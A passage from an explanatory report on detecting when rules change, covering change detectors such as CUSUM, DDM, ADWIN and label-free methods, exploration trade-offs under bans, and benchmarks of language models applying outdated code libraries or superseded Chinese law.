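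The gains were smaller on 29 streams of real data, where nobody knows exactly when the rules changed or whether old ones returned. Storing old rows averaged 83.8% accuracy, compared with 83.3% for keeping only the latest 1,000 rows and 81.5% for starting afresh. Keeping the latest 3,000 rows instead beat a version of the storage method on 21 of the 29 streams and ran about 2.5 times as fast. The storage method still had a slightly higher average accuracy, because it did much better on a few streams with sharp changes.

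## How fast can a learner detect that a rule has changed?

A learner that starts afresh after a rule change, or reuses examples from an earlier rule, must first detect the change. Suppose it monitors an open bridge and raises an alarm after 20 trips in a row without a crossing. If the city closes the bridge, the alarm comes within about 20 trips. But an open bridge sometimes goes that long without a crossing, so the learner would also raise a false alarm about every 72 trips. Waiting for 50 trips in a row without a crossing reduces false alarms to about one every 1,900 trips, but detecting a real closure can then take 50 trips.

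The *detection delay* is the number of observations between a change and the alarm it triggers. The *false-alarm rate* is how often alarms occur when nothing has changed, and researchers usually express it as the average number of observations before a false alarm. Requiring more evidence before raising an alarm makes false alarms rarer but lengthens the delay.

### The CUSUM test

Change detection began in factory quality control. Halme and Koivunen (2026), in *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection*, describe an early method by Shewhart, which raises an alarm when a single observation falls outside set limits. This method can't detect a bridge closure, because it's normal for a single trip not to cross the bridge. In 1954 E. S. Page proposed adding up the evidence from many observations. His *cumulative sum* test, or CUSUM, also works for yes-or-no outcomes, and *Bernoulli CUSUM and Bayes-Optimal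 Detection Ceilings for Trust Fraud* (2026) mentions an early use in monitoring death rates among surgeons' patients.

To detect a closure of the bridge, the test works as follows:

1. Start with a total W of 0.
2. After each trip, add the log-likelihood ratio, which is the logarithm of how much more probable the observation is if the bridge is closed than if it is open. A trip without a crossing adds ln(0.999/0.9), or about 0.104. A crossing adds ln(0.001/0.1), or about −4.6.
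3. If W falls below 0, reset it to 0.
4. Raise an alarm when W exceeds a threshold b.

The reset prevents the pooling error. Without it, W would fall to about −367 after 1,000 trips on an open bridge, then take about 3,700 trips on a closed bridge to return to 0.

Halme and Koivunen show that if nothing changes, a threshold of b gives an average of at least e^b observations before a false alarm. A threshold of ln 1000, or about 6.9, therefore guarantees an average of at least 1,000 trips. The true average for the closure test is much higher, at about 11,000.

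The delay depends on how much evidence each observation provides after the change. The average is the *relative entropy* D(P₁‖P₀), where P₀ and P₁ are the distributions before and after the change. The total has to rise from 0 to b, so

delay ≈ b / D(P₁‖P₀).

In 1971 Gary Lorden proved that, as the limit on false alarms becomes very strict, no other test can have a substantially shorter worst-case delay than CUSUM. Moustakides later showed that CUSUM is exactly optimal by Lorden's measure at every false-alarm limit. *Beyond boundaries* (Bartroff and Tartakovsky, 2024) traces much of Lorden's early work on the subject to collaborations with NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory.

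Lorden's measure assumes the worst possible timing for the change and the worst possible data before it. For a closure, the worst case is a crossing just before it, which usually leaves W at 0. The optimality result also requires independent observations and known probabilities before and after the change. In a simulation by Halme and Koivunen, CUSUM had the shortest worst-case delay, but other tests were faster when the change came later.

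Some changes are much easier to detect than a bridge closure. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) applies the same bound to language models that start producing false statements. Each trip past a closed bridge provides about 0.1 units of evidence, while each token (a word or part of a word) provides about 3.5 under a simple statistical model. Even a limit of one false alarm per 100 tokens therefore allows a delay of only 1.3 tokens.

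### Why bans take longer to detect than repeals

After a ban, 99.9% of trips add 0.104 to the total and 0.1% subtract 4.6. The average gain is

0.999 × 0.104 − 0.001 × 4.6 ≈ 0.100,

so with a threshold of ln 1000 the delay is about 69 trips. To detect a repeal, the learner reverses the signs. A crossing now adds 4.6 and a trip without one subtracts 0.104. Since 10% of trips cross the reopened bridge, the average gain is

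0.1 × 4.6 − 0.9 × 0.104 ≈ 0.367,

and the delay is about 19 trips. The formula is approximate. The repeal alarm can come only on a crossing, which raises the true average to about 21.

The difference arises because one crossing on a supposedly closed bridge is as strong evidence of a change as 44 trips without a crossing on a supposedly open one, so two crossings close together are enough to detect a repeal. If violations never occur, the first crossing proves that the bridge has reopened. This takes 10 trips on average, while detecting a ban still takes about 66. Making false alarms ten times rarer delays detection by about 23 more trips for a ban and 6 for a repeal.

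A temporary ban may therefore end before the learner notices it. If the city closes the bridge for 50 truck trips and then reopens it, the total will usually stay below the threshold.

Small changes to a rule take much longer to detect. In the earlier example, lowering the weight limit from 20 tonnes to 18 affected only 3 trucks in 100. A learner that watches only those trucks needs about 69 of their trips, or about 2,300 truck trips in all. A learner that counts all crossings together sees the crossing rate fall only from 10% to 9.7%, so it needs about 140,000 trips.

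The learner rarely knows in advance which trucks to watch. It could sort trips by weight, cargo, time of day and so on, but each extra test can raise its own false alarms. If it runs 20 such tests on every trip, it must raise each threshold by ln 20, or about 3, to keep the same overall guarantee against false alarms. That adds about 30 relevant trips to the delay in detecting a ban.

### When the asymmetry shrinks or reverses

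The gap in detection speed between bans and repeals depends on how people behave and what the learner can see. The table uses a threshold of ln 1000, except where a single observation is proof.

| Conditions | Delay for a new ban | Delay for a repeal |
|---|---|---|
| Use rate 10%, violation rate 0.1% | 69 trips | 19 trips |
| Use rate 10%, no violations | 66 trips | 10 trips |
| Use rate 1%, violation rate 0.1% | 1,025 trips | 491 trips |
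| Use rate 10%, violation rate 5% | 413 trips | 334 trips |
| Use rate 10%, and a camera visibly fines every driver who breaks the new ban before word spreads | 10 trips | 19 trips |
| Labels on bridge cases, 5% of them wrong | 3 labels | 3 labels |

When many drivers ignore a ban on crossing a bridge, a crossing is weak evidence that the ban has been repealed. Detecting a repeal then takes about as long as detecting a new ban, and both take a long time because traffic looks much the same whether or not the ban is in force.

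Visible penalties can reverse the asymmetry, making a ban faster to detect than a repeal. Just after a closure, drivers who haven't heard about it still cross on 10% of trips. If each of them gets a fine that the learner can see, the first fine comes after 10 trips on average and proves the ban. News of a repeal may also spread slowly. If only a fifth of drivers know that the bridge has reopened, 2% of trips cross it, and a test designed for a rate of 10% takes roughly 175 trips to raise an alarm.

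Fines help a learner detect a ban only while drivers are still breaking it, and they become rare once drivers know about it. Labels likewise remove the asymmetry only if the learner gets them equally often before and after the change. If the city labels only actual crossings, new labels become rare after a ban because few drivers still cross.

### Detectors that watch a predictor's errors

This form of CUSUM requires the probabilities before and after the change. Many detectors avoid this requirement by tracking a predictor's error rate, assuming that it will rise when the rule changes.

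The *Drift Detection Method*, or DDM, compares the error rate with its lowest level so far, as *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) summarises it. In its standard form it works as follows:

1. After each labelled case, update the error rate p and its standard error s.
2. Remember the values p_min and s_min from the moment when p + s was lowest.
3. Issue a warning when p + s reaches p_min + 2s_min, and raise an alarm when it reaches p_min + 3s_min.

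Suppose a predictor has been wrong on 5% of 1,000 cases when a rule change pushes its error rate to 30%. DDM raises an alarm after about 56 more cases. If the rule had been stable for 10,000 cases, the alarm would take about 175, because DDM averages new errors with all the old ones.

*Adaptive windowing*, or ADWIN, discards old data instead:

1. Add each new result to a window of recent results.
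2. Split the window into an older and a newer part, at many different points.
3. If the averages of the two parts differ by more than chance is likely to explain, report a change and drop the older part.

The window therefore grows while the data are stable and shrinks after a change.

Whether a learner detects a change also depends on what it predicts. A learner that forecasts whether each truck will cross the open bridge does best by always answering "no", which is wrong 10% of the time. After the city closes the bridge, that answer is wrong only 0.1% of the time. DDM signals a change only when errors rise, so it detects the repeal of a ban but not the ban itself.

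Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026), in *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?*, argue that detectors should react only to worsening performance, since nobody needs to act on an improvement. This makes sense for forecasts but not for constraints, because a new ban can make behaviour easier to predict, and the detector would then miss it. A learner that predicts verdicts and receives labels avoids this problem, because adding or lifting a ban makes some of its predictions wrong. ADWIN can also detect a fall in the crossing rate by comparing rates directly, without a predictor.

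### Estimating when the change happened

A learner that has to decide which data to keep needs a date as well as an alarm. Bayesian online change-point detection provides one by tracking the *run length*, the number of observations since the last change. Adams and MacKay set out the method in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* (2007):

1. Keep a probability for every possible run length.
2. At each new observation, let each run length either grow by 1 or drop to 0. The chance of dropping to 0 is called the *hazard*.
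3. Give more weight to run lengths whose data predicted the new observation well, and rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 1.

The learner can raise an alarm when a recent change becomes probable enough. To apply a simplified version of this method to the bridge, suppose the learner has just observed a legal crossing and assigns each later trip a 1 in 1,000 chance of bringing a closure. After 44 trips without a crossing, it calculates that the bridge is more likely closed than open, and after 72 the probability of closure reaches 95%.

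It can also estimate when the closure happened. If the bridge has closed, there is a 65% chance that it closed within 10 trips of the last crossing, and a 90% chance within 22. A learner that starts afresh can then keep most of the trips since the last crossing, instead of discarding everything before the alarm.

The list of possible run lengths grows by one with every observation. *Thompson Sampling in Switching Environments with Bayesian Online Change Point Detection* (2013) notes that Adams and MacKay keep the list manageable by dropping run lengths with very low probability.

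### How well do detectors work in tests?

Cerqueira and colleagues compared 14 detectors on seven real datasets. They shuffled each dataset to remove existing changes, then introduced a change at a random point. In one test they gave every case in one class the label of another class, which is a rule change. In another they removed cases with high values of one feature, which changes only the inputs. They repeated each test 50 times and tuned every detector on the datasets other than the one being tested.

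A detection counted only if it came within a time limit of 500 to 2,500 cases, depending on the dataset. Precision is the share of alarms that were correct, recall measures how reliably a detector found the changes, and F1 combines the two in a score from 0 to 1. SEED and STEPD, the two best detectors overall, compare recent results with longer-term ones. GMA tracks a moving average of errors, and ABCD(X) monitors only the inputs.

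| Detector | F1, sudden rule change | Recall, sudden rule change | Recall, gradual rule change | F1, sudden input change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEED | 0.37 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.24 |
| STEPD | 0.33 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.26 |
| ADWIN | 0.16 | 0.47 | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| GMA | 0.15 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| CUSUM | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.19 |
| DDM | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.78 | 0.16 |
| ABCD(X) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.02 |

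Even the best detectors missed many sudden rule changes. GMA found all of them, but only by raising alarms constantly, and just 8% of its alarms were correct for gradual rule changes. ADWIN scored higher at detecting input changes than rule changes, so an ADWIN alarm is poor evidence that the rule has changed.

CUSUM's low score is consistent with Lorden's theorem, because in these tests it monitored the errors of a classifier that kept learning, without being given the error rates before and after the change. The tests were easier than practice in one respect, because every label arrived immediately.

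Results also depend heavily on the predictor. In one of Iovine and colleagues' tests with a gradual change, DDM averaged about 238,000 cases between false alarms when it monitored naive Bayes, a simple predictor, but about 1,400 when it monitored a decision tree. It also missed fewer changes with the decision tree, 40% rather than 70%. None of the ten detectors tested on 16 datasets was best on every measure. ADWIN found the most changes but was prone to false alarms, while DDM raised fewer false alarms but was slower.

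### What else can look like a rule change?

An alarm means that the data have changed, but the cause may not be a new rule. The ban test's total tends to rise whenever fewer than about 2.2% of trips cross the bridge, whatever the reason, and the repeal test's total tends to rise whenever more do.

If a tunnel draws traffic away and bridge crossings fall from 10% of trips to 1%, the ban test will raise an alarm after about 100 trips even though the bridge is open. The ban doesn't apply to cars, so if they also use the bridge less, the tunnel is the more likely cause. The learner can also check trucks with deliveries right beside the bridge. They would stop crossing after a ban, but would have little reason to stop when a tunnel opens, because the tunnel is a detour for them.

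**A change in who is observed.** Suppose half the recorded trips come from a haulier that uses the bridge on 19% of its trips, and half from one that uses it on 1%. If the first haulier stops sharing its records, the recorded crossing rate drops from 10% to 1%. A learner that records which haulier made each trip can allow for this. *SUrvival Control Chart EStimation Software in R* (2023) describes a similar adjustment for hospitals, where the test uses a separate expected failure rate for each patient. If the learner uses a separate rate for each haulier, a trip without a crossing by the second haulier adds 0.009 to the total instead of 0.104.

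A lapse in enforcement can look like a repeal. If the police stop fining drivers, crossings of a closed bridge might rise from 0.1% of trips to 5%. A single new fine would show that the ban still applies, but an absence of fines is consistent with both a lapse and a repeal. To tell them apart, the learner needs evidence of the rule itself, such as the sign at the junction or an answer from the city. Another clue is whether the most cautious hauliers have started crossing again. A learner that uses fines as its labels is especially likely to mistake a lapse for a repeal, because its labels change while the rule stays the same.

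If half the drivers don't hear about a closure for the first 200 trips, about 5% of trips still cross during that time. The alarm will usually come only after those drivers have stopped crossing, so the learner may date the closure too late. Records of individual drivers can help the learner tell a closure from falling demand, because a driver who hears about a closure stops crossing abruptly, whereas falling demand makes many drivers cross less often. When the first drivers stopped is also a better guide to the closure date than the overall crossing rate.

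These distinctions matter because the right response depends on the cause. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* points out that research on detectors addresses whether something changed but not what to do next. In the simulations in *What Changed?* (Oda, 2026), retraining when only the inputs had changed used 2,000 labels and raised accuracy by just 0.2 percentage points.

Oda proposes a method for separating rule changes from input changes when a learner has labelled cases. The method trains two classifiers to predict whether a case comes from an older batch or a recent one. The first uses only the inputs, while the second also uses the verdict. If the verdict doesn't improve the prediction, the rule is the same in both batches, however different the inputs are. If the batches barely overlap, the method reports that it can't compare them. For example, a learner with no verdicts for heavy trucks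 from before the closure can't tell whether the rule for them has changed.

In 40 simulated runs, 30 of them with a change, Oda's method raised no false alarms, missed no changes and always identified the type of change correctly. Detectors that track errors often raised an alarm when only the inputs had changed, because the predictor made more mistakes on unfamiliar cases. The test was small and run by the method's own author, who notes that 40 runs can't rule out a false-alarm rate of up to about 9%.

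The method was also slow, taking 500 to 1,650 cases to detect a change, while another method that Oda tested detected the sharpest rule changes in 34 to 51 cases. When labels arrived 1,000 cases late, the delay in detecting a rule change rose from 1,300 cases to 2,300, but the delay in detecting an input change stayed the same.

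## What can a learner detect when it gets little or no feedback?

A learner that sees only the weights of trucks leaving a depot can't detect a change in the bridge's rules if the weights stay the same. The same limit provably applies to every monitor that works without labels.

### Why inputs alone can't reveal a rule change

Let x₁, …, xₙ be the inputs the learner has seen. Let A(x₁, …, xₙ) be 1 if the monitor raises an alarm and 0 if it doesn't. Then

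P(alarm) = Σ A(x₁, …, xₙ) · P(x₁, …, xₙ),

where the sum runs over all possible sequences of inputs. The rule, P(y|x), does not appear in this formula. If the rule changes but the distribution of inputs doesn't, the probability of an alarm stays exactly the same. A monitor that raises an alarm in 5% of weeks when nothing has changed will also raise one in 5% of weeks after a rule change, which is no better than chance. Neither more data nor a cleverer statistic can improve on this.

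This argument requires the whole sequence of inputs to keep its distribution. *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector* (Sanderink, 2026) makes this point in a version of the argument for stock-market models. If the depot's trucks have the same mix of weights as before, but trucks of similar weight start leaving together, a monitor could detect the new grouping.

Sanderink also tested the argument on images, using a monitor that averages a model's predicted errors over 10,000 items. The monitor's score is the chance that it ranks a changed batch above an unchanged one, so random guessing would score 0.5. It scored 0.955 when the images changed and exactly 0.500 when only the labels changed.

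Solozobov (2026), in *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*, ran a similar test on 1.37 million loans. When the outcomes changed but the applicants' details didn't, the four label-free measures did not change at all. None of the measures uses outcomes, so this result was guaranteed. The test confirms that the software works as intended but adds nothing to the proof. The problem still matters in practice for lenders because they wait a long time for labels. Solozobov reports that fraud labels typically arrive 30 to 180 days after a decision, and labels for consumer loans after 12 to 36 months.

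The proof doesn't apply to demonstrations by drivers who know the current rule, because their routes change when the rule does. But if the city lifts the ban without telling anyone, drivers keep avoiding the bridge, so the inputs stay the same and the proof applies.

### How well do label-free detectors work?

Many detectors work without labels. They can detect a rule change only if the inputs change too, as when a quarry starts sending heavy trucks to the bridge and the city responds with a ban. Tan, Shih and colleagues call a change in both the inputs and the rule "mixture drift" in *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025).

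Some designs try to ignore input changes that don't matter. Sethi and Kantardzic (2017), in *On the Reliable Detection of Concept Drift from Streaming Unlabeled Data*, count the cases a classifier is uncertain about. For a predictor that assumes a 20-tonne limit, these are trucks of about 20 tonnes. A rise in their number is a good reason to check the limit, but a rise in the number of 5-tonne vans is not. Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues (2021), in *STUDD*, train a second model to imitate the original and raise an alarm when the imitation gets worse. Both methods may give fewer false alarms than a detector that reacts to every input change, but neither can detect a new limit if the trucks stay the same.

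Lukats, Zielinski and colleagues (2024), in *A benchmark and survey of fully unsupervised concept drift detectors*, compared seven label-free detectors on 11 real data streams. Only one stream had known change dates for scoring the detectors directly. It contained five sudden changes, and the table shows each detector's best result.

| Detector | Average cases between false alarms | Average delay in cases | Share of changes missed |
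|---|---|---|---|
| D3 | 20,664 | 92 | 60% |
| BNDM | 4,927 | 146 | 0% |
| SPLL | 5,185 | 133 | 20% |
| CSDDM | 2,328 | 220 | 0% |
| OCDD | 3,348 | 340 | 20% |
| IBDD | 2,451 | 211 | 40% |
| UDetect | 1,446 | 248 | 20% |

D3, which trains a classifier to tell old inputs from recent ones, had the best overall score even though it missed three of the five changes. These figures also overstate how well the detectors would work in practice, because Lukats and colleagues tried many settings for each detector and the table shows the best result. A user who doesn't know when the changes happened couldn't choose the settings this way.

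Lukats and colleagues had to judge detectors on the other streams indirectly, by how accurate a classifier became when it was restarted after each alarm. This measure favours frequent alarms. IBDD had the best accuracy on five streams, although it was among the worst detectors on the stream with known change dates. Most standard artificial streams were also unsuitable because only their labels change, which a detector without labels cannot detect, so Lukats and colleagues had to create new ones in which the inputs changed too.

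Detectors that work without labels also react to changes that don't matter. Solozobov cites a study of supply-chain models by Eck and colleagues, in which every test for input change was highly significant but none of the changes mattered in practice.

### What can a monitor miss when it has labels?

Labels help a learner detect rule changes, but a monitor usually reduces them to a single number, such as an error rate, and some changes leave that number the same. Suppose a predictor assumes a 20-tonne limit when the real limit is 19, so it wrongly permits the 2% of trucks that weigh between 19 and 20 tonnes. The city then raises the limit to 21, and the predictor wrongly forbids the 2% of trucks that weigh between 20 and 21. The error rate stays at 2%, even though the predictor has gone from breaking the rule to being too cautious.

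An error rate can also rise when only the inputs change, as it did in Oda's simulations. Hinder, Vaquet and colleagues (2022) show in *On the Change of Decision Boundaries and Loss in Learning* that a fixed model's error can change while the best available model stays the same, and that the best model can change while the fixed model's error stays the same. They prove that the best model changes exactly when the rule does if the models are flexible enough and the learner measures error suitably. With less flexible models, such as linear regression, an input change alone can require a new model.

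*Conformal tests* score how typical each new case looks, then rank that score among the earlier ones. If nothing has changed, every rank is equally likely, so a long run of unusually high or low ranks is evidence of a change.

*Conformal Blindness* (Hallberg Szabadváry, 2026) shows that these tests can miss very large changes. In one simulation, each case had two numbers, x and y, which both averaged 0 at first, and y tended to be about half of x. The score was how probable y was, given x. The test found overwhelming evidence of a change when the averages of x and y moved to 2 and 2, but none when they moved to 20 and 10, because y was still about half of x and the scores looked the same as before.

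This blind spot is harmless for a learner that only needs to learn the rule. Only the inputs changed; the relationship between x and y stayed the same, and predictions of y remained just as accurate. But the blind spot has a more general cause. Hallberg Szabadváry (2026), in *Information-Geometric Blind Spots of Conformal Test Martingales*, proves for independent observations that no conformal test can detect a change that leaves the distribution of its scores the same. In one demonstration, the score was a classifier's confidence about images of handwritten digits. When each digit was replaced with a letter that had nearly the same score, the test did not detect the change. It quickly detected letters chosen without this matching.

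A learner that only counts bridge crossings can miss a rule change in a similar way. Suppose gravel trucks and tankers are equally common and equally likely to use the bridge when allowed. If the city closes it to gravel trucks and opens it to tankers on the same day, the total number of crossings stays the same. A learner that records each truck's cargo would easily detect the change.

The best score for detecting a particular change is the likelihood ratio, which CUSUM uses, but a score designed for one change can miss others. Using several scores covers more possible changes, but each score then needs a stricter threshold.

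### How much do a few labels help?

A few correct labels can reveal a rule change that no amount of unlabelled data would show. Suppose a city lowers its truck weight limit from 20 tonnes to 18, which changes the correct label for 3 trucks in 100. A learner that gets the correct label for one random truck a day will find a changed label after 33 days on average, and has a 95% chance of finding one within 99 days.

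The learner can do much better by choosing which trucks to ask about. If it knows that the rule is a single weight limit in whole tonnes, it can check whether the limit is still 20 by asking whether a 20-tonne truck may cross and whether a 21-tonne truck may. If the answers are yes and no, the limit hasn't moved. If it has moved, and the limit must be between 1 and 40 tonnes, the learner can find the new one with at most five more questions by halving the range each time. But these questions would not reveal a new ban on tankers, so some random checks are still useful.

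Researchers keep looking for ways to avoid labels because labels are expensive. Sethi and Kantardzic estimated that labelling 0.5% of the 500 million tweets posted each day would cost $50,000 a day. They propose using an alarm that needs no labels to decide when to buy them. This saves money, but a learner that buys labels only after an alarm will never buy any if the rule changes while the inputs stay the same. Buying a few labels on a regular schedule avoids this problem.

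Early signs of an outcome can also help when the final label arrives late. Sanderink tested a model that ranks stocks by their expected returns over 20 trading days. A monitor that used partial returns raised alarms a median of 25 trading days earlier than one that tracked a slow average of the final results. The simulation used past data for at most 100 stocks, so the size of the gain may differ on other problems. In the bridge example, a warning letter to the driver could be an early sign if it arrives weeks before the court confirms the fine.

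### Why obeying a ban hides its repeal

A learner that gets feedback only on its own actions faces a similar problem, even if every label is free and immediate. While it takes the tunnel, its feedback has the same distribution whether the bridge is open or closed, so no analysis of that feedback can reveal a repeal.

Helmbold, Littlestone and Long studied this kind of one-sided feedback in *Apple Tasting* (2000). Their learner examines apples one at a time and decides whether to taste each one. It finds out whether an apple is good only by tasting it. Tasting a bad apple and rejecting a good one both count as mistakes. A learner that wrongly believes all green apples are bad can reject them forever without discovering its error.

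Their solution starts with an algorithm designed for full feedback and makes it taste some apples it would otherwise reject. In their model, the rule that separates good apples from bad ones doesn't change, so what the learner finds out by tasting remains true. Likewise, if bridge bans never changed, a single crossing without violations or enforcement errors could show that the bridge would always be allowed.

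Old tests lose their value once the rule can change. Researchers study this with *bandits*, tasks named after slot machines. In a bandit, a learner repeatedly chooses between options and sees only the reward of the one it chose. If the rewards are fixed, a good learner tries the apparently worse options less and less often. The same strategy saves effort when rewards can change, but it leaves the learner open to large losses.

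Suppose a learner makes 10,000 trips and would test a ban 10 times if it never changed. If the trips are divided into 20 blocks of 500, at least 10 blocks contain no test. If the city lifts the ban at the start of one of those blocks, the learner makes at least 500 unnecessary detours before it finds out. Testing more often shortens the longest gap between tests, but the learner then breaks the ban more often while it is still in force.

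More generally, n tests in T trips leave gaps of roughly T/n trips between tests. If a failed test is about as bad as a detour, the learner can lose n to testing or T/n to detours, and at least one of these must be √T or more. Garivier and Moulines proved a general version of this trade-off in *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Switching Bandit Problems* (2011). If a learner's losses grow only as log T when nothing changes, they can grow at least as fast as T/log T when something does. A learner can therefore explore less often over time only if changes also become less frequent.

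### When is it worth testing a ban?

Suppose the detour costs 1 per trip, and on each trip there is a 1 in 500 chance that the city has lifted the ban. Discovering a repeal saves the learner 1 on each of the next 500 trips, or 500 in all. If the learner crosses to test the ban and the bridge is still closed, it pays a fine F.

After n trips, the probability that the city has lifted the ban is p = 1 − 0.998ⁿ. A test is better than never testing when

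500p > F(1 − p).

With a fine of 50, p has to exceed 50/550, or about 9%, which takes 48 trips. With a fine of 5,000, it has to exceed 91%, which takes about 1,200.

This calculation makes several simplifications:

- It compares testing now with never testing, although the learner could also test later. If the learner will keep driving indefinitely and a reopened bridge stays open, the cheapest schedule with a fine of 50 is a test about every 210 trips. Fines and unnecessary detours then cost about 210 in total before the learner discovers the repeal, compared with about 520 if it tests every 48 trips.
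- It assumes that the city never closes the bridge again. If a reopened bridge also has a 1 in 500 chance of closing on each trip, the probability that it is open never rises above 50%. A fine of 50 still makes a test worthwhile after about 50 trips, but a fine of 5,000 means that testing never pays.
- The learner knows how often repeals happen, catches every repeal with one test and always pays the fine if the bridge is closed. In practice, a crossing without a fine might only mean that no police officer was watching.

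The result is least reliable when a violation does serious harm. Suppose the city closed the bridge because it might collapse, and the harm of a collapse is 1,000,000. Under the formula, a test is still worthwhile after about 3,800 trips, because by then the calculated chance that the ban is over is 99.95%. But that figure comes entirely from the assumed repeal rate. If there is a 1% chance that the ban is permanent, the probability of a repeal never exceeds 99%, and testing is never worthwhile when the harm is above 49,500.

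The cost of asking the city, unlike the cost of testing the bridge, doesn't depend on how dangerous the bridge is. If a phone call costs 5, it is worth making once 500p exceeds 5, which takes 6 trips whether the harm from a violation would be 50 or 1,000,000. The city's answer could still be wrong or out of date, so a cautious learner might want a second source. Asking also avoids imposing a risk on people who didn't agree to the test, such as other drivers on the bridge.

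### What does it mean if nobody gets fined?

A learner can watch whether others are fined instead of risking a fine to test the ban itself. If it sees no fines, the ban may have been repealed, enforcement may have lapsed, everyone may be obeying, or the learner may not hear about fines.

A learner can learn from the absence of fines only if someone crosses. Suppose the police catch one in ten drivers who break the ban, and the learner hears about every fine. Each crossing without a fine then multiplies the odds of an enforced ban by 0.9, so 10 such crossings multiply them by about 0.35.

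Other rules can help a learner find out whether enforcement has lapsed. *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield, 2019) makes this argument about *silly rules*, which have no discernible direct effect on anyone's welfare. Breaking a silly rule does little harm, so people can use these rules to find out whether their community still punishes violations.

For example, suppose the city requires trucks to display a permit sticker on the left side of the windscreen rather than the right. Drivers get this wrong on 5% of trips, and the police again catch one in ten. If the police are still enforcing the rules, the learner should hear about a sticker fine every 200 trips on average, and the chance of hearing about none in 1,000 trips is only 0.7%. But drivers cross the closed bridge on 0.1% of trips, so the chance of hearing about no bridge fines in 1,000 trips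 is 90%, even if enforcement hasn't changed.

Hadfield-Menell and co-authors tested the idea in simulations of groups whose members benefit from belonging only if enough of them punish violations. Members can't directly observe how many others are willing to punish, so they learn from what happens when someone breaks a rule. Silly rules helped a group survive a sudden loss of confidence if enough members were willing to punish, because members soon saw that enforcement still worked. If too few were willing, silly rules made the group collapse sooner, so members didn't stay in a group that couldn't protect them.

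These benefits depend on silly rules taking little effort to follow and enforce, and on the people who enforce them also enforcing important rules. If parking inspectors check stickers and the police guard the bridge, a sticker fine is little evidence of how well the bridge is guarded. The simulations are based on assumptions about how people learn and punish, so they show that the mechanism could work, but not how much real communities rely on it.

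A learner also can't tell from sticker fines which rules are in force. If the city lifts the bridge ban but keeps the sticker rule, the fines continue, and a learner that treats them as evidence about the ban will keep taking the detour.

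## Which version of a rule do language models apply when the rule has been revised?

A language model learns by predicting the next word of a document from the words before it. Its training documents span many years and include web pages, court judgments, manuals and computer programs. Many of them describe or follow rules that have since changed. A web page directing truck drivers to take the bridge usually stays online after the city closes the bridge, and the page may not show when its advice was correct.

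Suppose the training documents include 9,000 pages from when the bridge was open and 1,000 from after the closure. A model that learned only how often each statement appears would predict that trucks may cross, which is the pooling error again. But language models also learn from context, so if pages that mention 2026 describe the closure, a model can learn to continue with "closed" after a mention of 2026 and "open" after a mention of 2019. It has then learned one fixed rule that takes the date as an input, just as a night ban takes the time of day.

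A model can apply the right version of a rule only if it has learned that version, works out which date matters, and uses that date. A program has to match the version of the software on the machine where it will run. A court usually applies the law that was in force when the events happened. If a truck crossed a bridge in March and the city closed the bridge in May, a judge who hears the case in September should still apply the March rule. The model may also never have learned the newest version, because its training data stop at a fixed date, the *knowledge cutoff*.

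### Computer code

Programmers build on *libraries*, which are collections of ready-made functions. The people who maintain a library sometimes declare a function *deprecated*, meaning that it still works but they recommend a replacement and may later remove it. *Don't Use a Cannon to Kill a Fly* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of PyTorch, a machine-learning library whose maintainers have deprecated `torch.svd()` in favour of `torch.linalg.svd()`. If they remove the old function, code that calls it will cause an error. Public code contains both forms, and a line of code doesn't show which version of the library its author had.

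*When LLMs Lag Behind* (Ashik, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an early study of eight Python libraries in which Wang and co-authors found that language models used deprecated functions 25% to 38% of the time. The models included GPT-3.5, which is now several generations old.

*GitChameleon 2.0* (Misra, Islah and colleagues, 2025) sets a broader task of 328 programming problems, each of which names a library version, and runs the models' code in that version. In one problem, GPT-4o mini failed to draw a chart with version 0.13.0 of the Seaborn library because it used a setting that this version had replaced with two others. The best models solved 48% to 51% of the problems. Models did considerably better when they saw the error message and tried again, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet rising from 49% to 66%. A failure could be an ordinary bug, so these results, from July 2025, don't show how often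 a model followed older usage.

Ashik and colleagues tested what happens when a model's memory conflicts with instructions in its prompt. They collected 270 changes to Python libraries, all released after December 2023 and so too recent to be in the training data of the 11 models they tested. Of these changes, 45 replaced a deprecated function, 128 changed how an existing function works, and 97 added a new function. Each model had to write a short program using the updated function, given a brief description of the change either alone or with the full documentation.

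Another model judged whether each program tried to use the update, and Ashik and colleagues then ran the programs that did. With only the description, 75% of programs tried to use the update, and 43% of those ran. With the documentation, 93% tried, and 66% of those ran. Asking the models to reason first and then check their own code raised that 66% to about 74%. GPT-4o mini, the strongest model in the study, produced a working program with the updated function on 57% of all 270 tasks with only the description, 72% with the documentation, and 80% when also asked to reason and check its code.

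Outdated memory explains only part of the remaining failures. In the best condition, 195 of the 2,970 programs ignored the update, but only 16% of those, or about 1% of all programs, used the old function instead. Another 781 tried to use the update but failed to run, most often because the model passed the wrong arguments, some of which may have been old ones. Even with the documentation, only about 64% of the programs that tried to use a new function ran, compared with 58% for changed functions. Models have no old usage of new functions to remember, so outdated memory might explain only the small gap between the two.

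### Court cases before and after China's Civil Code

China's Civil Code took effect on 1 January 2021 and replaced separate laws on contracts, property, marriage and other subjects. Courts still apply the old laws to many disputes about events before that date. In *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used this transition to build TALD-Bench, a collection of 51,956 civil judgments from 2022 to 2024, half of which apply the old laws and half the Code.

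The model reads the facts and the plaintiff's claims, without the court's reasoning, and lists the legal provisions that apply. Huang and colleagues compare its list with the provisions the court cited. The score is the number of provisions the model got right, including the version, divided by the number on either list. Suppose the court cited three provisions of the old Contract Law. A model that names two of them and one irrelevant provision scores 2/4, or 50%. If it names all three but cites the Code's versions, it scores zero.

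Huang and colleagues averaged four runs, each with 100 old-law and 100 new-law cases. The last column of the table gives the old-law score when the instructions also reminded the model to consider when the events took place and whether the law applies retroactively.

| Model | New-law cases | Old-law cases | Old-law cases with a reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 70.1% | 23.7% | 41.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 73.0% | 14.8% | 33.0% |
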